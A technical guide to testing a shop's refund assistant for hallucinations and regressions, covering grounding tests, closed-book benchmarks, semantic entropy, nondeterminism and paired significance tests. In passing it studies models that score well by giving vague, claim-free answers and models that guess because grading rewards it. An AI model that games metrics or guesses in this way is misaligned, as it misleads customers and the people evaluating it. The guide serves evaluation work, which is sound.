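On an ordinary item, you can't always tell whether the model used the documents. Thirty days is a common refund period, so the model could give the right limit without reading the policy. The shop can add three kinds of item that show whether the model used the documents.

In the first kind of test item, the documents lack the answer. For example, a customer asks whether opened headphones qualify for store credit, but the test leaves out the paragraph about opened goods. The assistant should say that it can't tell, or pass the question to a person. Test items can also use records with blank fields. When Niu and colleagues gave models business records with empty fields, some models treated an empty field as a "no". A refund assistant might similarly take a blank "gift receipt" field as proof that the customer doesn't have one. To keep the set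 balanced, each of these items needs a matching item that includes the missing information.

In the second kind, the documents conflict. Suppose the search component fetches both last year's policy, with a 14-day refund window, and the current one, with 30 days. A claim that the window is 14 days would pass any checker that accepts support from a single document, even though the current policy contradicts it. The item's criteria have to specify what the assistant should do, such as follow the policy with the later date, or point out the conflict if neither has a date.

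In the third kind, the shop alters a document. If a test copy of the policy says 40 days, the headphones customer is owed a full refund on day 35. An assistant that still says 30 days did not get that number from the document. The altered text can also contradict common knowledge, such as by defining a week as five days. FACTS Grounding requires the model to follow its document even when it conflicts with outside knowledge. The judge has to do the same, and one of the FACTS prompts tells it not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Altered pages must never enter the index that serves customers, so the test program should insert them directly into the request.

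The shop should report results for these items separately, which could show that a new model relies more on its memory than the old one did.

### Separating search failures from invented claims

If the search component fetches the page on gift cards instead of the refund window, the model may summarise that page faithfully and give a useless answer. The groundedness score will stay high while the score against the reference answers falls. Comparing the two gives a first indication of what went wrong:

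| Matches the reference | Grounded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model added a claim or answered from memory, or the checker is wrong |
| No | Yes | The search component fetched the wrong page, the page itself is wrong, or the answer leaves something out |
| No | No | The model invented or misread something, perhaps because the right page was missing |

The last row is ambiguous, because a model may invent an answer only when its documents don't contain one. The shop can check for this by running each item twice, once with the live search component and once with a frozen set of passages, saved in advance and known to contain the answer. Everything else stays the same. Suppose the assistant normally gets 45 of the 50 gift-return items right in both runs. If the live score falls to 35 and the frozen score stays at 45, the problem is in the search component or its documents.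 If both scores fall to 35, the search isn't the main cause, and the shop should look at the model, the prompt and the settings.

The second arm doubles the cost of a run, so the shop might use it only for some items or after a drop. The shop also has to update the frozen passages whenever the policy changes. A cheaper check is a short program that counts how often the search component fetched the right policy paragraph. The shop already has the data for this, because each item records the paragraph its answer depends on and each run stores the fetched passages.

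Maiorano measured search and groundedness separately and found that they can move in opposite directions. In a test on scientific claims, adding a reranker, which reorders the search results, lowered the share of queries with a relevant document in the top five from 85% to 81%, while the groundedness of the answers rose from 0.479 to 0.525. The drop amounts to three of the 80 queries, and each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence that rerankers have this effect. Groundedness differed much more between models in a comparison on financial questions, averaging 0.777 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.387 for GPT-5.2 with the same search settings. A team that switched from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2 could see a large drop in groundedness without any change in its search component.

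### Grounded answers that are false or useless

A groundedness check doesn't test whether the documents themselves are correct. If someone mistypes the refund window on the policy page as 300 days, every answer that repeats the mistake will pass, even though it promises refunds the shop doesn't owe. Only comparing answers with a reference answer that staff wrote independently of that page will reveal the error. The check also can't detect true information that an answer leaves out.

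The easiest way to score well is to say very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but doesn't explain the fall. FACTS Grounding therefore has its judges decide separately whether an answer meets the request, and it counts answers that don't as failures. This lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule was lenient because an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed.

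The refund assistant could likewise tell every customer, "Your options depend on our refund policy." A change in length can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Niu and colleagues found that longer answers generally contained more hallucinations, so an update that only shortens the assistant's replies may raise the share that are fully supported. The shop should plot groundedness alongside the score against the reference answers, the average number of claims per answer and the share of answers with no claims. It also needs a rule for answers without claims, because a program that divides zero supported claims by zero will either crash or, if someone has coded around the error, perhaps score the answer as fully supported.

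## Checking facts when the model has no documents

A customer returning a cable asks the refund assistant which connector the iPhone 15 uses. The shop's refund documents don't mention phones, so the model has to answer from its training or reply "I don't know". A groundedness check would mark any answer "not found", whether it was true or false.

Closed-book questions test the model's memory. Suppose the shop writes 100 of them about products and consumer law and keeps them separate from the 400 refund items. Each night the test program sends them to the model with the usual system prompt and settings, but with document and web search switched off. For a question about a product's connector, "USB-C" might be correct and "Lightning" wrong. "I'm not sure, please check the box" is an abstention, as is any answer that amounts to "I don't know" or "I can't tell."

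### Questions with one checkable answer

The best-known closed-book test is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) explains that limiting the test to short answers makes factuality much easier to measure, but leaves open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each question must have a single answer that is supported by evidence and won't change over time.

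Many of the questions were still faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified*. They kept one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They dropped 809 more because of publishers' settings on how AI companies may use their pages. They then balanced the topics and answer types, which left 1,218 questions before the final cuts.

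Next, Haas and colleagues removed or corrected questions whose sources disagreed, and gave numeric answers an acceptable range. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 during these steps, although the model hadn't changed. Adding the ranges accounted for the last 1.9 points, measured on the same 1,073 questions. Finally, they discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. Because they favoured hard questions throughout, a score of 55.6 doesn't mean the model gets nearly half of ordinary questions wrong.

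They also found an easy way to find weak grading instructions. They had the LLM judge grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars an astronomer could classify per hour; the reference answer was 200 and the model answered 180. Another asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, and the model replied that it couldn't find him and that he might have played at a lower level. The shop has to decide whether a reply like that is an abstention or a wrong answer. Otherwise, a new model that hedges more could change the score only because the judge grades such replies inconsistently.

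### Three ways to count wrong answers

On the baseline run, the assistant gets 60 of the 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. A developer then adds "always give the customer a definite answer" to the system prompt. On the next run, the assistant gets 66 right and 32 wrong, and abstains on 2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers / all questions | 60% | 66% |
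| Error rate: wrong answers / all questions | 24% | 32% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 24/40 = 60% | 32/34 = 94% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| Net score: correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 36 | 34 |

The hallucination rate and the net score follow the AA-Omniscience benchmark's definitions. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of its answers are false. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

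The new prompt raises accuracy and F1 but lowers the net score. If the other 84 answers kept their grades, the assistant guessed on 14 questions it used to decline and got 6 of them (43%) right. Any correct guess raises accuracy. On average, a guess raises the net score if its chance of being right is above 50%, and raises F1 if that chance is above half the current F1, here about 33%.

For a shop, giving 8 more customers in 100 a false answer probably matters more than giving 6 more a true one. The shop should store the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so it can calculate any of these measures later. The hallucination rate is also unstable when a model answers nearly every question correctly. If the assistant got 95 of 100 questions right, one wrong answer in place of an abstention would raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

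### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 6,000-question benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program built on language models wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. The models being tested get no documents or tools and are prompted to answer only if they're confident.

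An LLM judge then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The judge marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the judge marks the question not attempted. A partially correct answer counts as a question not answered correctly, but not as a wrong answer.

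When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, and their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table gives autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Max", "high" and "medium" are reasoning-effort settings. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published net scores.

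| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | not given | not given | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | not given | not given | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | not given | not given | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 4% | 11% |
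| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | not given | not given | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. On these numbers, Fable is the better choice of the two for factual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer wrong answers than either, but leaves many more questions unanswered.

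The rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, so a change to the default effort could shift a team's closed-book scores even if the model stays the same.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very few questions. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

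The questions changed during the autumn too. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and the firm warns on its results page that most models score lower on it because of the dataset, not because they got worse. Published results can also change for other reasons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered some of its figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch, so a copied figure needs a date beside it.

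Artificial Analysis runs the full set once per model. Jackson and colleagues justify this with ten repeat runs of several models, in which the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question out of 6,000 moves a score on the −100 to 100 scale by more than 0.005. The standard deviation is therefore below half a point on the −100 to 100 scale. The shop's score on its 100 questions will vary much more from night to night.

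### Does the grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues in two parts that the way models are trained and tested leads them to state falsehoods. The first part extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model learns to produce likely text, and for an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, there may be no pattern from which to work out the right answer. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if the data contain no errors.

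The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

In an example from OpenAI's summary of the paper, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5 Thinking Mini on SimpleQA if only accuracy is counted. o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5 Thinking Mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%.

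Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. With *t* at 75% it costs three. Under the three-point penalty, the shop's score falls from −12 to −30 after the prompt change, a much clearer signal than the net score's fall from 36 to 34. The shop can choose the penalty by asking how many unanswered customers it would accept to avoid misinforming one.

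They want this change made to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards. They think a separate hallucination test would do little while every other test still rewarded guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing, but finds the same incentive in training. The reward models used to train chatbots can favour confident, fluent answers over accurate ones. Even WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale instead of pass or fail, may score "I don't know" below an answer with minor hallucinations. If training also rewards guessing, changing the leaderboard benchmarks would fix only part of the problem.

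Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30% of their questions. This commercial objection is fair for general chatbots but weaker for a refund assistant, whose owner may have to honour a false promise and can pass hard questions to staff.

A penalty can also reward a model for not answering. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 at their launch. No real model did this, as all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions, but the possibility is a good reason to publish accuracy beside any penalised score. The threshold also works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate this.

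A newer model can guess much less than its predecessor without knowing less. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, while accuracy rose by four points.

Some widely followed rankings have since adopted part of the remedy. Artificial Analysis's main index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. Under those weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest gains from one more guess only if its chance of being right is above 50%. For a model that answers 80% correctly and abstains on the rest, the threshold is about 71%.

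### Long answers

Most of what an assistant writes is longer than a single name or number. A reply explaining how to post lithium batteries, for example, might make ten factual claims, eight true and two false.

FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, scores an answer by the share of its claims that are true. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each make one claim. A second step looks up Wikipedia passages and checks whether they support each statement. On biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, human checkers found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's answers. Errors were more common for obscure people and towards the end of an answer. The automated version came within two percentage points of the human scores.

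A model can raise a percentage like this by saying little, just as it can raise a groundedness score. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in 2024. It checks facts using Google Search instead of a fixed collection of documents. A model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own and drops facts that aren't relevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs several searches before deciding whether the results support it.

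SAFE's results go into a score that also measures how much the answer covers. The tester sets *K*, the number of facts a reader would want. If *K* is 20 and an answer gives 5 facts, all true, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 40%. An answer with 18 true facts and 2 false ones has 90% precision and 90% recall, so it scores 90%.

On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. These results don't show that it can replace expert review, since the researchers were judging their own tool.

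SAFE also makes the search engine part of the grader, which is a problem for a nightly test. A fact might be supported on Monday but not on Tuesday because Google ranked the pages differently. The shop should save the passages the searches returned and, when a score changes, regrade the old and new answers with the same evidence. As in a groundedness check, an unsupported fact may still be true, so staff should read the flagged facts.

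### Checking for agreement between samples

Some methods need neither a reference answer nor a search engine. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, on the theory that made-up answers will change each time.

Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "two years" and "24 months" look different and mean the same. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues solved this in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Another language model sorts the answers into groups, placing two answers together if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups,

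*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. In a simple version that counts answers, suppose the shop asks ten times how long the warranty on a certain kettle lasts. If all ten answers mean two years, *H* is 0. If five mean two years, three mean one year and two mean three years, *H* is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, and the shop should distrust any single answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. For long answers, they split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions repeatedly.

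Semantic entropy measures disagreement, so it misses any error that the model repeats. If the training data contained an old leaflet that gave the kettle a one-year warranty, all ten answers may say one year, and *H* will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They exclude common misconceptions that a model learned from bad data. Asking a second model won't help if it learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

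The method also raises false alarms on questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a good travel adapter. Its results also depend on how much randomness the model uses when it picks words. If a provider lowered the default randomness, the answers would agree more and the entropy would fall, even though the model itself had not changed.

Items in a golden set have reference answers, and comparing the model's answers with these also catches errors it makes repeatedly. Semantic entropy is more useful on live questions, where it can pick out answers whose meaning changes when the model is asked again, so that staff can read them.

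### Invented products and invented citations

A customer might misread a label and ask about the warranty on a product that doesn't exist. The shop can test how the assistant handles this by asking about a made-up model number from a real headphone brand. Any specific warranty period in the answer is wrong, and the assistant should say that it doesn't recognise the product. *HalluLens* includes a test of this kind, with questions about invented things.

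Someone should search for each invented name before using it, and again every few months in case a manufacturer adopts it. The set also needs matching questions about real but obscure products to stay balanced.

Models can also invent citations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* reports that lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained made-up cases they had believed were real.

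A citation check has three steps. A program first looks up the source in a database, such as a court register for cases or a library catalogue for books. It then compares the author, title and date with the record, because models sometimes attach a real author to a title that nobody wrote. Last, a checker reads the source and decides whether it supports the claim, as in the groundedness check. The first two steps take few enough resources to run on every answer. A dead web link may point to a page that used to exist, and an archive of old pages can often show whether it did.

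### Facts that change, and web search

"What is the newest iPhone?" is a poor closed-book question because its answer changes every autumn. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, that allows only fixed facts, such as the capital of France, and facts with a date in the question, such as who was US president in 1995. Every answer must also appear in Wikipedia, so that a model has probably had the chance to learn it.

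An out-of-date answer key can make scores drop on the night the shop switches to a newer, better-informed model. The key still lists last year's answer, so the old model passed by giving it and the new model fails by giving this year's.

Jackson and colleagues estimate the month in which each question's answer first became public. The shop could record that date too. If a model fails only on facts that appeared after its training data ends, a new prompt could not fix those failures, although the model should still have abstained.

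Web search removes most of this difficulty and changes what the test measures. With search on, a correct answer shows that the assistant found a suitable page and read it properly, regardless of what the model remembers. Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified to run without any tools for this reason. A search may also turn up a public test's answers, which is another reason to write private questions.

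If the shop's assistant can search the web for customers, the shop needs to run the test both with and without search and score each version separately. It should also log whether the model searched. If closed-book accuracy jumps from 60% to 90% overnight, for example, the log may show that search was back on and the model was looking up the answers.

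## Telling a real drop from noise between two runs

The refund assistant got 360 of its 400 items right on the baseline run and 352 right tonight. To judge whether this two-point drop is a regression, the shop needs to know how much the score varies between runs when nothing has changed.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score is uncertain partly because the test covers only a sample of possible questions. The assistant got 94% of the shop's 300 randomly sampled items right, but a different 300 might have been a little easier or harder. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. The usual binomial formula for it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), where *s* is the score and *N* is the number of items. Here it gives 1.4 points, so the assistant's true success rate on customers' questions could plausibly be from 91% to 97%.

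Most of this uncertainty cancels out when the shop compares two nights, because it asks the same questions on both and a hard question stays hard. Rerun noise doesn't cancel. If the assistant answers a question correctly two times in three, it will pass that item on some nights and fail it on others. If item *i* has probability *pᵢ* of passing, and the program asks each of the *N* items *K* times, the variance of the score between runs is

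Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*K* × *N*²)

Suppose the assistant always gets 340 of the shop's items right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time. The first two groups add nothing to the sum of the item variances, and the other 40 items add 0.25 each, or 10 in total. With one answer per item, the variance of the score is 10/400², so the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points, or about three items. The binomial formula gives 1.5 points for the same 90% score because it also includes the effect of choosing different questions.

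The shop doesn't know these probabilities, but it can run the unchanged system twice and count the flips. Item *i* flips with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so the 40 uncertain items produce about 20 flips. The standard deviation of the difference between two such runs is roughly the square root of the number of flips, divided by *N*, which here is √20/400, or 1.1 points. Tonight's drop is 1.8 times that.

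The baseline should be an ordinary run or an average of several. If the shop ran the set five times and stored the best score, its baseline would be about 0.9 points too high on average, and later nightly runs would look worse than they were.

These statistical methods are not new. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separated the two uncertainties for language-model tests at a time when published scores rarely came with error bars.

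### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Most of the noise between runs is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer each time.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines prompted a Qwen3 model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

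The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it there. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,000 + 8, which would round to 1,010. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the shop's answer can depend on how busy the provider is.

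A rounding error changes the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, so models that reason at length are especially unstable. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 points on a 30-problem maths competition and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. The variation almost disappeared when they did the arithmetic at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

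Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for a widely used serving engine. A team that rents its model can't turn on such a mode unless the provider offers it.

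Lowering the temperature below the customers' setting can also hide errors. The assistant may always get a question right at temperature zero but only 60% of the time at the customers' setting, where 40% of customers who ask it get a wrong answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for reasons like this. The effect on the score can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero.

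### How much identical runs differ

On 30 September 2026, Arnob, an engineer at the consultancy Verne, ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 school maths problems at temperature 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so a rule that treated a 3-point gap as a regression would have raised a false alarm for 22% of the pairs. A paired test, which compares the runs item by item, flagged none of them. In five more runs at temperature zero, the model's answer changed on only one problem.

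A consultancy ran this small test on a small model, but the scores fit the theory. Their standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the binomial formula gives 3.0, which is nearly the same ratio as in the shop's example.

In a much larger measurement, Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings for each model, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, compared with roughly 2 from the binomial formula. They were never lower at temperature zero, and in one case the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. An agent makes many decisions in sequence, so an early difference can change the decisions that follow.

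These figures come from other models and tasks, so the shop still has to measure its own noise. One extra baseline run costs about $5.

### The paired test

Kübler and colleagues test for a regression by looking only at the items whose results flip between two runs. If nothing has changed between the runs, an item with probability *p* of passing goes from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and from wrong to right with the same probability. Each flip is therefore as likely to be a loss as a gain, however hard the item is. The number of losses then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in as many fair coin tosses as there are flips.

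If *n* items flip and *b* of them are losses, the probability of seeing at least that many losses by luck is

[C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, which means that an unchanged assistant will trigger a false alarm on up to one night in 20. Those alarms add up for a shop that tests every night.

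The statistician Quinn McNemar published a two-sided version of this test in 1947. Kübler and colleagues use a version that is one-sided, so it tests only for drops, and exact, so it works even with few flips.

The table compares it with an unpaired test, which uses only the two total scores. The baseline is 360 out of 400 in every row.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Tonight's score | Paired p-value | Unpaired p-value |
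|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 88% | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 6 | 88% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 10 | 88% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 8 | 86% | 0.0035 | 0.04 |

The first three rows have the same score, but the evidence for a real drop is very different. Eight losses and no gains would be hard to explain as luck. With 18 losses and 10 gains, the same two-point drop could easily be noise. In the last row the drop is significant under both tests, but the evidence is much stronger under the paired test.

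Kübler and colleagues tried their test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They compared the original model with a plain rerun, with the same model on other hardware, and with several versions that need fewer computing resources. The 8-bit cache in the table stores, in compressed form, the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed.

| Change | Items that flipped | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | p-value |
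|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different chips | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model (FP8) | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |

The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache flipped almost the same share of items, but only the cache made the model worse. Counting flips without their direction would not have shown this difference. An unpaired test would typically overstate the uncertainty in such comparisons by a factor of about 2.2. Noise can also be spread very unevenly. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from the 5,000 maths problems.

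A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.3 points lower with the 8-bit cache (p = 0.025). Kübler and colleagues present this as proof that the method can detect very small losses, but it's their least convincing result. They tested 17 variants, so one or two p-values that low could occur by chance, and another of their three ways of combining the benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.076.

Those three ways of combining benchmarks also apply to slices. Pooling all the flips works best when everything gets a little worse. Testing the single worst benchmark works best when the damage is in one place, provided the test corrects for having picked the worst. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, performs reasonably in both cases. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. This could in theory raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, though it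 stayed below 15% in their simulations.

Suppose seven of the shop's 18 losses concern gift returns, and no gift-return item improved. Taken alone, seven losses and no gains have a p-value of 0.008. But the shop has eight slices and would have noticed the same pattern in any of them, so a cautious correction multiplies the p-value by eight, to 0.06. That is weak evidence of a regression, but it gives staff a good reason to read the gift-return answers first.

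### How small a drop the test can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true drop that the test will find with a stated probability. For the paired test it is approximately

(1.645 + 0.842) × √(*f*/*N*)

where *f* is the share of items that flip. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of finding a real drop, called the power, at 80%. If 7% of the shop's 400 items flip, the result is 3.3 points, or about 13 items. A real two-point regression would give a significant result on only about 45% of nights.

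The shop can improve on this by adding items or repeating existing ones. The table is based on the assumption that all flips are rerun noise, and on the earlier cost of $5.04 for 400 answers.

| Items | Answers per item | Minimum detectable effect | Nightly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 3.3 points | $5.04 |
| 400 | 1 nightly, 10 in the baseline | 2.4 points | $5.04 |
| 400 | 4 in both | 1.6 points | $20.16 |
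| 1,600 | 1 | 1.6 points | $20.16 |

The second row is the best bargain. Repeating the baseline ten times costs about $50 once, and every later comparison benefits.

Four answers to each of 400 questions can substitute for one answer to each of 1,600 only when measuring the score on those 400 questions. If an update breaks answers about gift cards and the set has two questions about them, asking both four times won't show how many customers are affected, but adding more questions would. In Miller's example, there are 198 questions and two models that do poorly on somewhat different questions. Increasing the answers per question from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at about 6.6.

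Repeats usually help more than this example suggests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on the same questions and found that rerun noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing the answers lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

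Arnob estimates that Verne's test could detect a change of 8.15 points with one run of 150 problems, 3.6 with five repeats and 1.4 with 500 problems and ten repeats. The last two figures are extrapolations from identical runs, so they leave out the uncertainty that repeats can't remove.

When the shop repeats questions, it has to average the scores for each question before running the significance test. Suppose the assistant answered every question ten times each night, and its answers to a given question never varied within a night. Counting every answer separately would turn 18 losses and 10 gains into 180 and 100, and the p-value would fall from 0.09 to about one in a million without any new evidence.

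### Graded scores and related questions

When an item's score isn't simply right or wrong, such as an average across several answers or a judge's score from 1 to 7, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. The test takes the difference between the two nights' scores for each item, randomly reverses the signs of these differences and recalculates the average. After many thousands of repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of random averages that show a drop at least as large as the observed one.

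Converting graded scores to passes and fails before comparing runs discards information. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the permutation test on the graded scores gave a p-value of 0.00001. Converting the scores to passes and fails gave a p-value of 0.042.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, shows how to check the whole procedure on graded answers. An unchanged model answered 220 prompts twice, and an LLM judge scored each answer on a seven-point scale. The average difference between the two sets should be zero, and it was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08. A clear difference would have meant that the judge or the analysis was faulty. Only 8% of the variance in the comparisons came from the judge, so adding prompts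 would improve precision more than using a better judge. Measuring a change to within about 0.1 points requires 220 prompts, and measuring it to within 0.05 requires about 1,100.

All these tests assume that the items are independent. If the golden set includes four phrasings of one question, they will often pass or fail together. In the row with 24 losses and 8 gains, suppose the losses came from six questions with four phrasings each, and the gains from two such questions. Counting each question once gives six losses and two gains, and the p-value rises from 0.0035 to 0.14.

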